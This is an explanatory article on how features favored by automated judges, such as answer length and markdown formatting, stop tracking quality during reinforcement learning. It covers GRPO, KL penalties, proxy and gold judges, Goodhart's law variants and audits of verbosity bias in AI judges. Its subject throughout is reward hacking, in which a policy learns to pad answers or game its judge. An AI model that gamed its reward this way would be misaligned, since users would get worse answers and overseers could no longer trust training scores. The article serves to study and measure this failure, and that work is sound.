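# When Judge-Favored Features Stop Tracking Quality During Reinforcement Learning

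## What it means for a feature to decouple from quality

A feature of a model's answers, such as their length or the number of details in them, decouples from quality when having more of it no longer goes with higher quality. This can happen when a large language model is trained by reinforcement learning against an automated judge. The judge scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score stands in for quality because people could not rate by hand the hundreds of thousands of answers that a single run can produce. Judges of this kind tend to give extra credit for features like these, which are easy to see and count. Early in a run the answers often deserve that credit, since a fuller answer is often a better one. Later they can keep getting longer while their quality levels off or drops.

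Suppose a chatbot's answers average 200 tokens at the start of this stage and 800 at the end. (A token is a word or a piece of one, and 200 tokens make roughly 150 English words.) At the start, a user who asks how to treat a minor burn gets a short paragraph about cool running water and a clean dressing. A third of the way through, the answer is better because it also includes the number of minutes under the tap and the signs that call for a doctor. By the end it has headings, a dozen bullet points, a shopping list, a disclaimer, a summary and some suggestions for further reading, and the shopping list probably doesn't improve it. The added text stopped helping somewhere in between, but the judge's score doesn't show where because it rose from the first step to the last.

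### The training loop

Reinforcement learning starts from a model that already answers questions tolerably well. Developers produce this model, called the SFT model, through supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect good answers and train a model to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gave the recipe its standard form. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations written by contractors, then trained the resulting SFT model with reinforcement learning. During that stage, the model is usually called the policy.

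The loop has four steps.

1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt in a batch. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, who train on medical and scientific questions, draw 16 answers per prompt.
2. A proxy judge scores every answer. The proxy judge is whichever reward model or AI judge supplies the training reward.
3. An update algorithm changes the policy's weights so that answers with above-average scores become more probable and the rest less so.
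4. The updated policy writes the next batch.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common update algorithm, defines "above average" within a group of answers to the same prompt. Answer $i$ gets the advantage $(R_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $R_i$ is its score and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. A score therefore matters only relative to the others in its group.

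In the burn example, the policy writes 16 answers that range from 150 to 260 tokens. If the judge scores the longer ones slightly above the group's mean, the update makes answers like them a little more probable, and the next group of 16 is a little longer on average, even though nobody asked for length. Each update has a small effect, but a run contains many of them. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses 600 steps per run, each with 64 prompts and 8 answers per prompt, for a total of about 307,000 scored answers.

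### Reward models and rubric judges

Proxy judges come in two main types. A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number instead of text. To train one, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt and then used every pair in the ranking as an example. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a less preferred answer $y_l$, the reward model $r$ learns to make this loss small:

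$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A score difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 2 means odds of about 7 to 1 that a labeler would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues placed it at the average score of the labelers' demonstrations.

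An AI judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to read an answer and grade it. Many recent recipes give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and have it mark each criterion as met or not met. In Gunjal and colleagues' version, a strong language model writes 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and labels each by importance. With their weights, a small rubric for the burn question might consist of an essential criterion (weight 1.0) that the answer recommends cool running water, an important one (0.7) that it explains when to see a doctor, an optional one (0.3) that it mentions pain relief, and a pitfall criterion (0.9) that it avoids recommending ice or butter. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. An answer that meets every criterion except the one about the doctor gets 2.2/2.9, or 0.76, and adding a sentence on when to see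 a doctor raises the reward to 1.0. Content that no criterion covers does not affect the reward.

*RubricArmor* (2026) weights all criteria equally, so the reward is the fraction of criteria met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) allows negative weights for faults and gives credit when the answer avoids those faults.

### The KL penalty and checkpoints

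Left alone, the loop pushes the policy wherever the scores lead. Many recipes therefore include a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy moves away from the SFT model. (KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ.) The reward for an answer $y$ becomes

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the policy's probability of writing $y$, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the SFT model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that both models are equally likely to write costs nothing. With $\beta$ at 0.005, the main setting in the rent-seeking paper, an answer whose logarithm reaches 100 loses 0.5 from its score.

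*Lecture 10* of Lambert's post-training course gives the policy that maximizes this objective. It multiplies the SFT model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the SFT model, while a small one concentrates probability on the answers the proxy judge scores highest. The penalty measures only distance from the SFT model, so it penalizes a useful new sentence and an empty one equally if their probabilities have moved equally far.

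*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used a divergence penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. Lambert recounts that it set a target divergence instead of fixing the penalty's weight $\beta$, and a controller adjusted $\beta$ by at most 2 percent at a time. Since then, some recipes have used a small constant $\beta$ and others no penalty at all. Lambert lists the GLM-5 and Kimi recipes among those without one.

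Developers also save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during a run. A 600-step run that saves one every 20 steps produces 30 checkpoints, and developers can test each one on the same questions.

### Gold judges, plateaus and reversals

A judge-favored feature is a measurable property of an answer that raises the proxy judge's score. Length is the running example because it is easy to count and, according to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, the easiest surface feature to over-optimize. Headings, bullet points, confident wording and the number of specific claims can also be judge-favored features.

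Testing on fresh prompts with the same proxy judge does not show whether a feature the judge favors still improves quality. Lambert distinguishes overfitting from over-optimization. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, by the same measure. In over-optimization, the proxy score rises on new prompts too, because the policy has become better at earning it, but the score is a flawed measure of quality. Researchers therefore need to evaluate with a judge that was not used in training, as well as on held-out prompts.

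That held-out judge is the gold judge, a stronger or independent judge that plays no part in training and serves as the best available estimate of quality, though it also makes mistakes. The terms proxy and gold come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), who used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller ones on its labels in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three frontier models from different developers, which they call the reference panel. The usual reason not to train against the better judge is cost. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) put the price of their gold judge at 20 times that of their proxy judge, which is affordable for periodic checks but too expensive for every answer at every step. Using the stronger judge for the reward would also make it the proxy judge, so another gold judge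 would be needed.

A gold judge makes it possible to measure the link between a feature and quality. Suppose one checkpoint writes two answers to the burn question, one 100 tokens longer than the other, and the gold judge scores the longer one 0.1 higher. The feature–quality slope for this pair is 0.1 per 100 tokens. Both answers must respond to the same prompt, because hard questions draw long answers and a comparison across prompts would mix the effect of difficulty with the effect of length. While the slope is positive, longer answers are better. The feature has decoupled from quality when the slope has fallen to zero or below.

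Decoupling over a whole run takes one of two forms. As the proxy score keeps rising, the gold score either stops rising (a plateau) or falls (a reversal). *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, combines the two, defining reward overoptimization as a proxy score that keeps improving while quality stops improving and eventually gets worse. They are worth separating because a run can end on the plateau, and getting a padded answer of unchanged quality is different for a user from getting a worse answer.

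The decoupling point can be expressed as a training step or as a level of the feature. In the burn example, "step 200" and "400 tokens" might describe the same moment in one run, but a second run with a stronger KL penalty could reach 400 tokens much later.

### Overstatement, cause and onset

The claim that a model has learned to game its judge usually contains three claims: that the proxy score overstates quality, that a particular feature causes the overstatement, and that it began at a particular step. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) explain that these claims are hard to establish because true quality is usually unobservable, an AI judge has many entangled biases, and nobody knows when the hacking began. They model the judge's score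 as the sum of true quality, a bias term that depends on the answer, and random noise. They define reward hacking as the bias term growing on average while true quality stays flat or falls.

A proxy score can overstate quality without doing harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy equal to true quality plus a constant. Such a judge scores every answer too high but still ranks them all correctly. Under GRPO the constant cancels out, because the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. A judge that understates quality at every step can still be dangerous if its scores rise while quality falls. Reward-model scores have no natural zero, so the proxy–gold gap, the difference between the two judges' scores for the same answers, is meaningful only after researchers put both judges on a common scale, for instance by setting the SFT model's average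 to 0 and its spread to 1. Yang and colleagues decline to interpret the size of the gap. They look at whether the two curves diverge during training, because a fixed bias in either judge can shift a curve up or down but cannot change its shape.

If the proxy score increasingly overstates quality, length is not necessarily the reason. The 600 extra tokens in the burn answer came with headings, bullet points, a disclaimer and perhaps an invented statistic, and the judge could be overrating any of these. Identifying the responsible feature takes an intervention. In the rent-seeking paper, Wang and colleagues use eight automatic rewrites, each of which removes one behavior, such as formatting or closing summaries, and leaves the remaining text word for word. Both judges then score the answer again, and the change in the gap between their scores is the share due to that behavior. The other approach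 is to build the bias in. The reward-hacking testbed CHERRL, which comes from the paper with the three obstacles, adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's score whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature, such as self-praise. This makes the cause certain, but a planted bonus may behave differently from the biases that judges acquire by themselves.

### Why the final model cannot date the change

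The third claim concerns onset, the training step at which the feature decoupled from quality. Many evaluations compare the model before and after training, which can provide some evidence for the first two claims but none for the onset. Three invented runs show why. In all three, answers grow from 200 to 800 tokens and the proxy score rises by the same amount. Scores are in standard deviations above the SFT model's average.

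| Step | Answer length (tokens) | Proxy score, all runs | Gold score, run A | Gold score, run B | Gold score, run C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 200 | 400 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 400 | 600 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 600 | 800 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The top and bottom rows alone don't distinguish the runs, because each run gained 0.6 in quality and ended with a proxy–gold gap of 1.2. Run A never decoupled, as every additional 200 tokens came with another 0.2 of quality. Run B's quality stopped rising at step 200, so its last 400 tokens added no quality. Run C's quality peaked at step 400 and then fell, so its final model was worse than the checkpoint saved at step 400.

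Run A also shows that the gap can widen without the feature having decoupled from quality. Its gap grows at every checkpoint while its answers keep getting better, so the proxy judge is exaggerating a real improvement.

The rent-seeking paper's capture index summarizes this in one number, 1 minus the gold gain divided by the proxy gain. An index of 0 means that quality rose as much as the proxy, 1 means that quality did not change, and anything above 1 means that quality fell. Over the whole run, the index is 0.67 for all three invented runs, but between steps 400 and 600 it is 0.67 for run A, 1 for run B and 1.5 for run C.

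Researchers also cannot use the final model in place of earlier versions to find the decoupling point. They can have it write many answers to the burn question and measure the slope among them, but those answers will cluster around 800 tokens, where a slope of zero is consistent with decoupling at either 300 or 700 tokens. Asking it for short answers does not help much, because a 300-token answer from a policy that has spent 600 steps learning to write long ones may differ from what the policy wrote when 300 tokens was its normal length.

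Researchers can estimate when a feature decouples from quality by having the gold judge score a series of checkpoints on the same held-out prompts. Wang and colleagues, in the rent-seeking paper, score every 10 steps, Yang and colleagues every 20, and Mahmoud and colleagues every 25. The spacing limits the precision. If scores taken every 20 steps are highest at step 240, quality could have peaked anywhere between steps 220 and 260, even without noise in the scores. The gold judge does not have to run during training. If researchers save each checkpoint's answers to the held-out prompts, they can score them later, when a better judge is available.

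## Why a feature that tracks quality can stop tracking it

A feature such as answer length can stop tracking quality even if the judge doesn't change. Training changes which answers the policy writes, and a judge that ranked the early answers sensibly may rank the later ones badly.

### A worked example with length

Let $L$ be the length of an answer in hundreds of tokens, and let its true quality be $q = 6L - L^2$, where $6L$ is the benefit of more text and $L^2$ is the burden on the reader, which grows faster. The judge measures quality perfectly but then adds 4 points per hundred tokens, so its score is $r = q + 4L = 10L - L^2$. The SFT model writes 100-token answers, and reinforcement learning lengthens them until the score stops rising. The slopes at each length below are in points per hundred tokens.

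| Length (tokens) | Quality | Judge's score | Slope of quality | Slope of judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 9 | +4 | +8 |
| 200 | 8 | 16 | +2 | +6 |
| 300 | 9 | 21 | 0 | +4 |
| 400 | 8 | 24 | −2 | +2 |
| 500 | 5 | 25 | −4 | 0 |

Up to 300 tokens, longer answers are better, and the judge only overstates the improvement. The decoupling point is at 300 tokens, where the slope of quality reaches zero. The slope of the judge's score there is still +4, all of it from the bonus, so answers keep getting longer until quality falls fast enough to cancel the bonus. This happens at 500 tokens, where training ends with a quality of 5, the same as at the start.

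As a simple stand-in for the KL penalty, we can add a penalty $\lambda(L-1)^2$ for moving away from the SFT model's 100 tokens. The policy then settles at $L = (5+\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, where $10L - L^2 - \lambda(L-1)^2$ is highest.

| $\lambda$ | Final length (tokens) | Final quality | Course of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 5 | Quality rises to 9, then falls back (reversal) |
| 1 | 300 | 9 | Training stops at the best length, with no loss |
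| 3 | 200 | 8 | Training stops too soon |

The judge has the same bias in all three runs. A setting of $\lambda = 1$ is not good in general. If the judge's bonus is $b$ points per hundred tokens, the best penalty is $\lambda = b/4$, so a developer would have to know the size of the bias to choose it. With $\lambda = 1$, training stops at 200 tokens if the judge is unbiased and at 400 if the bonus is 8, and quality is 8 in both cases.

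### Diminishing returns outside the judge's experience

The example assumes that extra text eventually lowers quality, but a feature can also stop tracking quality in other ways. Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants. In the regressional variant, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise. In the extremal variant, optimization moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, acting on the proxy breaks its link to the goal. In the adversarial variant, another agent's behavior breaks that link.

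Diminishing returns belong to the extremal variant. Suppose labelers only ever compared answers of 100 to 200 tokens. Over that range the quality curve stays within 0.25 points of the straight line $2 + 3L$, and a reward model that learned this line would rank every pair of lengths correctly. At 500 tokens it would give 17 points to an answer worth 5. The model's score keeps rising with length, so answers would keep growing until a penalty or the end of the run stopped them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency and distinguish it from a change of regime, where the relationship changes past some boundary. For example, if readers give up after one screen of text, the slope drops suddenly at that length.

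Gao and colleagues illustrate the extremal variant with answer length. They expected this variant to be the main reason gold scores fell in their experiments, though they did not isolate length to check. They mention in a footnote that they had seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

If diminishing returns alone explain the decoupling, quality depends on length and not on when in training the policy wrote the answer. Length and quality should then decouple at about the same number of tokens in runs with different penalties, and a 300-token answer should be equally good at step 100 and step 600.

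### Selection on a noisy signal

Some of the SFT model's long answers are long because they are informative, and others because they ramble. Training that favors long answers gets more of both. In the simplest model of this, the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise. Gao and colleagues show that if quality follows a normal distribution and the noise is also normal (or stays within a very narrow range), the share of any proxy gain that is real is

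$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the noise has twice the variance of quality, a third of the proxy's gain is a real gain in quality. Run A in the previous section fits this pattern, since its gold score rose steadily at a third of the proxy's rate. This type of noise widens the gap between the proxy and gold scores indefinitely, but it never makes the gold score plateau or fall.

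Heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, can erase the gain in quality entirely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models optimization as keeping only answers whose score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, the average quality of the surviving answers eventually returns to the starting average, because almost every extreme score comes from an extreme error. Even then, average quality cannot end up below the starting level, because with independent noise a better answer is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass the threshold. Independent noise therefore can't explain a run that ends with a model worse than the SFT model.

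To test whether real reward models have such errors, Kwa and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked approximately normal. They concluded that the falls seen by Gao and colleagues probably came from dependence between error and quality, meaning that the answers the judge overrates most are also worse. They inferred this from two fairly small open reward models, and they allow that OpenAI's models may have had heavier tails.

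Dependence alone isn't enough either. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) model quality and error as correlated normal variables. Average quality is then a linear function of the score, so it cannot rise and later fall. If quality varies more than error, average quality rises without limit, a case they call benign, even though the correlation between score and quality among answers above the threshold shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. A vanishing correlation among top-scoring answers is therefore weak evidence that quality has stopped improving. In their second model, the error is heavy-tailed and larger when quality is low, and quality falls to its minimum as the score grows.

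### Padding in place of elaboration

The text that makes an answer longer can also change during training. When an SFT model gives a longer answer to the burn question, the extra text is usually elaboration, which adds information. Padding adds length without information, for example by restating the question or giving a second summary. Suppose that throughout training, each hundred tokens of elaboration adds 3 points of quality, each hundred tokens of padding removes 1, and the judge rewards both equally. When 80 percent of the added text is elaboration, another hundred tokens raises quality by 2.2 points on average. When that share drops to 20 percent, another hundred tokens lowers quality by 0.2 points on average. The average effect is zero when elaboration makes up a quarter of the added text.

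The share probably falls because the policy runs out of elaboration to add. There are only so many true and relevant things to write about a minor burn, and the policy has to get them right, but it can always add another closing summary. If the judge scores elaboration and summaries about equally, the updates reinforce whichever is easier to produce.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms this is metric manipulation, a causal effect in which something raises the measure without affecting the goal. It also resembles what they call the cobra effect, named after a story in which British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In their model of the effect, an agent finds a cause of the metric that was constant or unobserved when the regulator chose that metric, and then changes it. Padding fits this model well. If the answers that labelers compared contained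 little padding, a reward model could hardly have learned from those comparisons how much it lowers quality. The analogy doesn't require the policy to intend anything, since a padded answer only has to score well.

Gao and colleagues discuss a related case in which length and quality go together only because informativeness causes both. They expect the result to look like noise, with answers getting longer but no better. This holds if the padding is harmless, but if it wastes the reader's time or buries the important sentence, longer answers become worse.

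Padding and diminishing returns can produce identical gold curves, but they differ when answer length is held fixed. Under padding, a 300-token answer from step 600 is worse than one from step 200 because more of it is filler. A 300-token cap would fully solve the problem in the worked example, but a policy that has learned to pad can still fill 300 tokens with padding.

### What a correlation at the start guarantees

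A judge can do well on the SFT model's answers and still fail through any of these mechanisms. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the behavior of a base policy, which for a chatbot is the SFT model. It says reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. In one of the paper's simulations, a few autonomous cars regulate traffic, and average speed is the proxy for short commutes. The two are correlated among human drivers, but the optimized cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic speeds up while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

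Their threshold is lenient in one respect. The unpenalized run in the length example lost 4 points of quality along the way, but it does not count as reward hacking because it ends at exactly the quality it started with.

A high starting correlation offers less protection than one might expect. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible answers whose true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A flawed judge scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest score, but the starting model rarely writes it. Suppose the SFT model writes it 1 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The judge's correlation with quality is then about 0.94. Reweighting the SFT model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, as the KL penalty implies, gives these results:

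| KL weight $\beta$ | Share of the worst answer | Average judge's score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 1% | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 3% | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 0.005 | 52% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 0.0025 | 98% | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Moderate optimization mostly shifts probability from the mediocre answer to the good one. Once the mediocre answer is nearly gone, the policy can raise its score only by replacing the good answer with the bad one, which raises the score by 0.02 points and lowers quality by 0.5 points.

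Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on what can happen to quality. Let $\Delta q$ and $\Delta r$ be the changes in average quality and average proxy score since the SFT model, $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_r$ their standard deviations over the SFT model's answers, and $\rho$ the starting correlation. Then

$$\frac{\Delta q}{\sigma_q} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta r}{\sigma_r} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

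Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the policy is from the SFT model and grows very quickly when the policy concentrates on answers the SFT model rarely wrote. The theorem assumes that the correlation is positive and that the policy writes nothing the SFT model could never have written, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the error. In the three-answer example at $\beta = 0.05$, $\chi^2$ is 0.78 and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.61 standard deviations of quality, compared with an actual gain of 0.80. For a policy that writes only the worst answer, $\chi^2$ is 99 and the bound allows a loss of up to 2.36 standard deviations, compared with an actual loss of 2.26.

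The bound suggests penalizing $\chi^2$ instead of KL, but it doesn't guarantee better quality. The developer also needs an estimate of $\rho$, which requires some access to true quality. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on a language model, with a larger reward model standing in for true quality. The SFT model's true reward was 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with the best $\chi^2$ penalty to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is small, and each result is for that penalty's best strength, which a developer could not have identified without the true reward.

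The theorem does not explain why quality should first rise and then fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric reason. It represents a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid shape with flat faces, and any reward function is a direction in that space. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true one, moving along it from a starting point inside the shape improves the true reward until the policy hits a face. The policy then has to move along the face, which may lower the true reward. This decline comes from limits on what the policy can do, not from diminishing returns to any feature. A chatbot with an 800-token cap is a plausible example. Below the cap it can add both facts and headings, but once it reaches the cap, more headings mean fewer facts.

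Karwowski and colleagues sampled small simulated environments with random pairs of true and proxy rewards, and found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. The percentage depends on how they sampled, so it isn't an estimate for chatbots, but it shows that reversals are common, though not inevitable. They also prove a rule for when to stop training. If the angle between the two rewards is known to be within some limit, the true reward won't fall as long as the proxy gain per unit of movement stays above a threshold, which grows with that limit. Below the threshold, at least one true reward consistent with the limit would be falling.

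The same reasoning works in the length example. A developer who knows that the judge's bonus is at most 4 points per hundred tokens can be sure that quality is rising while the judge's score rises faster than that. The training log shows this rate without a gold judge, and it falls to 4 at 300 tokens, the best length. If the developer only knows that the bonus is at most 6, the rule stops training early, at 200 tokens. In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every fall but lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

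### When weak optimization makes a biased judge harmless

Some bias is unavoidable, but it may not matter if training doesn't optimize too hard. *Embedded Agency* (2019) partly supports this, arguing that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart and that optimizing too hard produces atypical ones. In the worked example, any penalty with $\lambda \ge 1$ keeps the answers at 300 tokens or fewer, where every step improves them despite the judge's bias.

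Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the exact condition. They study a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, but their theorem covers any bounded property of an answer, including its quality. For the ideal policy under a KL penalty with a large weight $\beta$, the change in the average of a property $g$ on one prompt is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{SFT}}(g, r)$$

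which is the covariance of $g$ and the judge's score among the SFT model's answers, divided by $\beta$. Weak optimization therefore improves quality if better answers to the same prompt tend to score higher at the start, however large the judge's bias. The approximation fails as $\beta$ shrinks, because a few rare answers with extreme scores can dominate and flip the sign. That is what happened to the three-answer model between $\beta = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.005$.

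The condition can fail from the first step. If the SFT model in the length example already wrote 400-token answers, its quality would start at 8 with a slope of −2, and the judge's slope would be +2. Training would then make the answers longer and worse at every penalty strength, and a stronger penalty would only reduce the damage. The covariance, like the feature–quality slope, has to be measured within each prompt, but it can then be averaged across prompts.

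A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee that the policy has been only weakly optimized against the judge. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, because occasionally writing an answer with an enormous score adds almost nothing to the divergence. When the heavy tail comes from the judge's errors, such policies may be no better than the SFT model. Gao and colleagues similarly note that, with ordinary reward models, a tiny but well-targeted change can substantially alter a policy's behavior while adding little KL divergence. In their runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a stronger penalty ended the run earlier on the same curve, though they warn that this result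 may be sensitive to their training settings.

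## How much human and AI raters favor longer, more detailed answers

Training against a judge exploits preferences that the judge already has, so researchers can measure how strongly raters prefer long answers without doing any training. They collect a fixed set of answers, have people or AI judges rate them, and check how often the longer ones win. The result is hard to interpret because a longer answer may win because it is better.

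### Separating length from content

Most of these studies use pairwise comparison, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one or calls a tie. The crudest measure of length preference is the correlation between the difference in length and the rater's choice. It shows whether longer answers tend to win, but not whether they are better or just padded.

Comparing only answers of similar quality helps separate a preference for length from a preference for quality. *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that grade spoken answers, found that when raters had called a pair a tie, every judge it tested tended to favor the longer answer (p < 0.01). But this matching depends on the ratings. If the raters also favor length, a tie between a long answer and a short one suggests that the short one had better content.

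Researchers can also have a language model rewrite an answer at greater length. The instructions for the rewrite affect what a preference for the longer version means. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) has the model add relevant sentences that contain no new information. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models, has the model add more explanation, thorough detail on each step and additional context, at two to three times the length. A judge that prefers the second kind of rewrite may be rewarding the added explanation rather than the length. When the added text is purely redundant, an unbiased judge should call a tie if the padding is harmless, or pick the shorter version if it wastes the reader's time.

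If the better answer in each pair is known, researchers can measure length bias as a difference in accuracy. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) takes the judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer and subtracts its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter. A judge that is right 90 percent of the time in the first case and 60 percent in the second has a length bias of 0.3. Researchers who have many votes but no known right answers usually use regression, as do the two best-known corrections for length.

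### AI judges from 2023 to 2026

Zheng et al. (2023), who introduced the MT-Bench benchmark and popularized language models as judges, were among the first to report that these judges favor long answers. Saito et al. (2023) found in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than humans did, at least in their setting.

Two audits from 2026 disagree about whether AI judges still favor longer answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons. The highest correlation between length difference and verdict for any judge was 0.010. They conclude that judge validation no longer needs to prioritize verbosity bias, though they limit this conclusion to standard pairwise prompts.

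Soumik (2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers in *Judging the Judges*. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the correct verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer answer minus the share in which it picked the shorter one. All five judges also appear in the larger audit.

| Judge | Length–verdict correlation (Norman and colleagues) | Net preference for the longer answer (Soumik) |
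|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

A score of +0.44 means that Llama picked the longer answer in 22 more pairs than it picked the shorter one. The negative scores come from net differences of 2 pairs for GPT-4o and 6 for Claude, which chance could easily produce, so the evidence that Claude prefers concise answers is weak. (One of the paper's summary claims is that all five judges penalize expansion, which contradicts its own figures.)

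The audits differ mainly in what varies within a pair besides length. MT-Bench pairs come from different models and often differ a lot in quality, so length has less influence on the verdict. In Soumik's pairs the content is supposed to be the same, so little besides length differs. *AudioJudge* fits this explanation, since the length preference there mostly affected pairs that were close in quality and hardly changed how the judges ranked models. Switching off built-in reasoning can't explain the difference, because none of the seven models for which Norman and colleagues did this are in the table.

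If the longer answers on MT-Bench tend to be better, an unbiased judge would show a positive correlation, not one near zero. The differences between judges are too small to interpret, because by chance two unrelated quantities measured on 2,391 pairs would typically have a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction.

The expansion pairs probably better predict what happens in training, because GRPO compares answers that one policy wrote to the same prompt, and these tend to be more alike than answers from two different models. A preference that only breaks ties would hardly change a leaderboard, but it could influence a training run for hundreds of steps.

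Formatting had a stronger effect than length. When Soumik gave the judges the same content in markdown (headings, bold text and lists) and in plain prose, the net preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama, but only +0.10 for GPT-4o. Two human annotators who rated 30 of these pairs chose markdown 57 percent of the time on average, compared with 73 to 97 percent for the four judges other than GPT-4o, though the human sample is small.

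Some attention to length is useful, since a shorter answer may be incomplete. Soumik also included 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a mechanically truncated copy of the longer one, and all five judges picked the complete answer at least 88 percent of the time. Reward models don't all favor longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, one of five reward models picked the correct solution to math problems 84 percent of the time when it was verbose and 50 percent when it was concise, while the other four picked it more often when it was concise.

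### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark of 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction, and a judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared the baseline model's answers under different prompts with its own normal answers. Its win rate rose from 50 to 64.3 percent when they told it to answer with as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9 percent when they told it to be concise while keeping all the necessary information.

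Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. With the baseline held constant, the predicted probability that the tested model wins on instruction $x$ is

$$\text{logistic}\Big(\theta + \phi \tanh\big(\Delta / s\big) + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's strength, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between its answer and the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ is the weight of length in the verdict. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The last term accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions. After fitting the regression, the researchers set $\Delta$ to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

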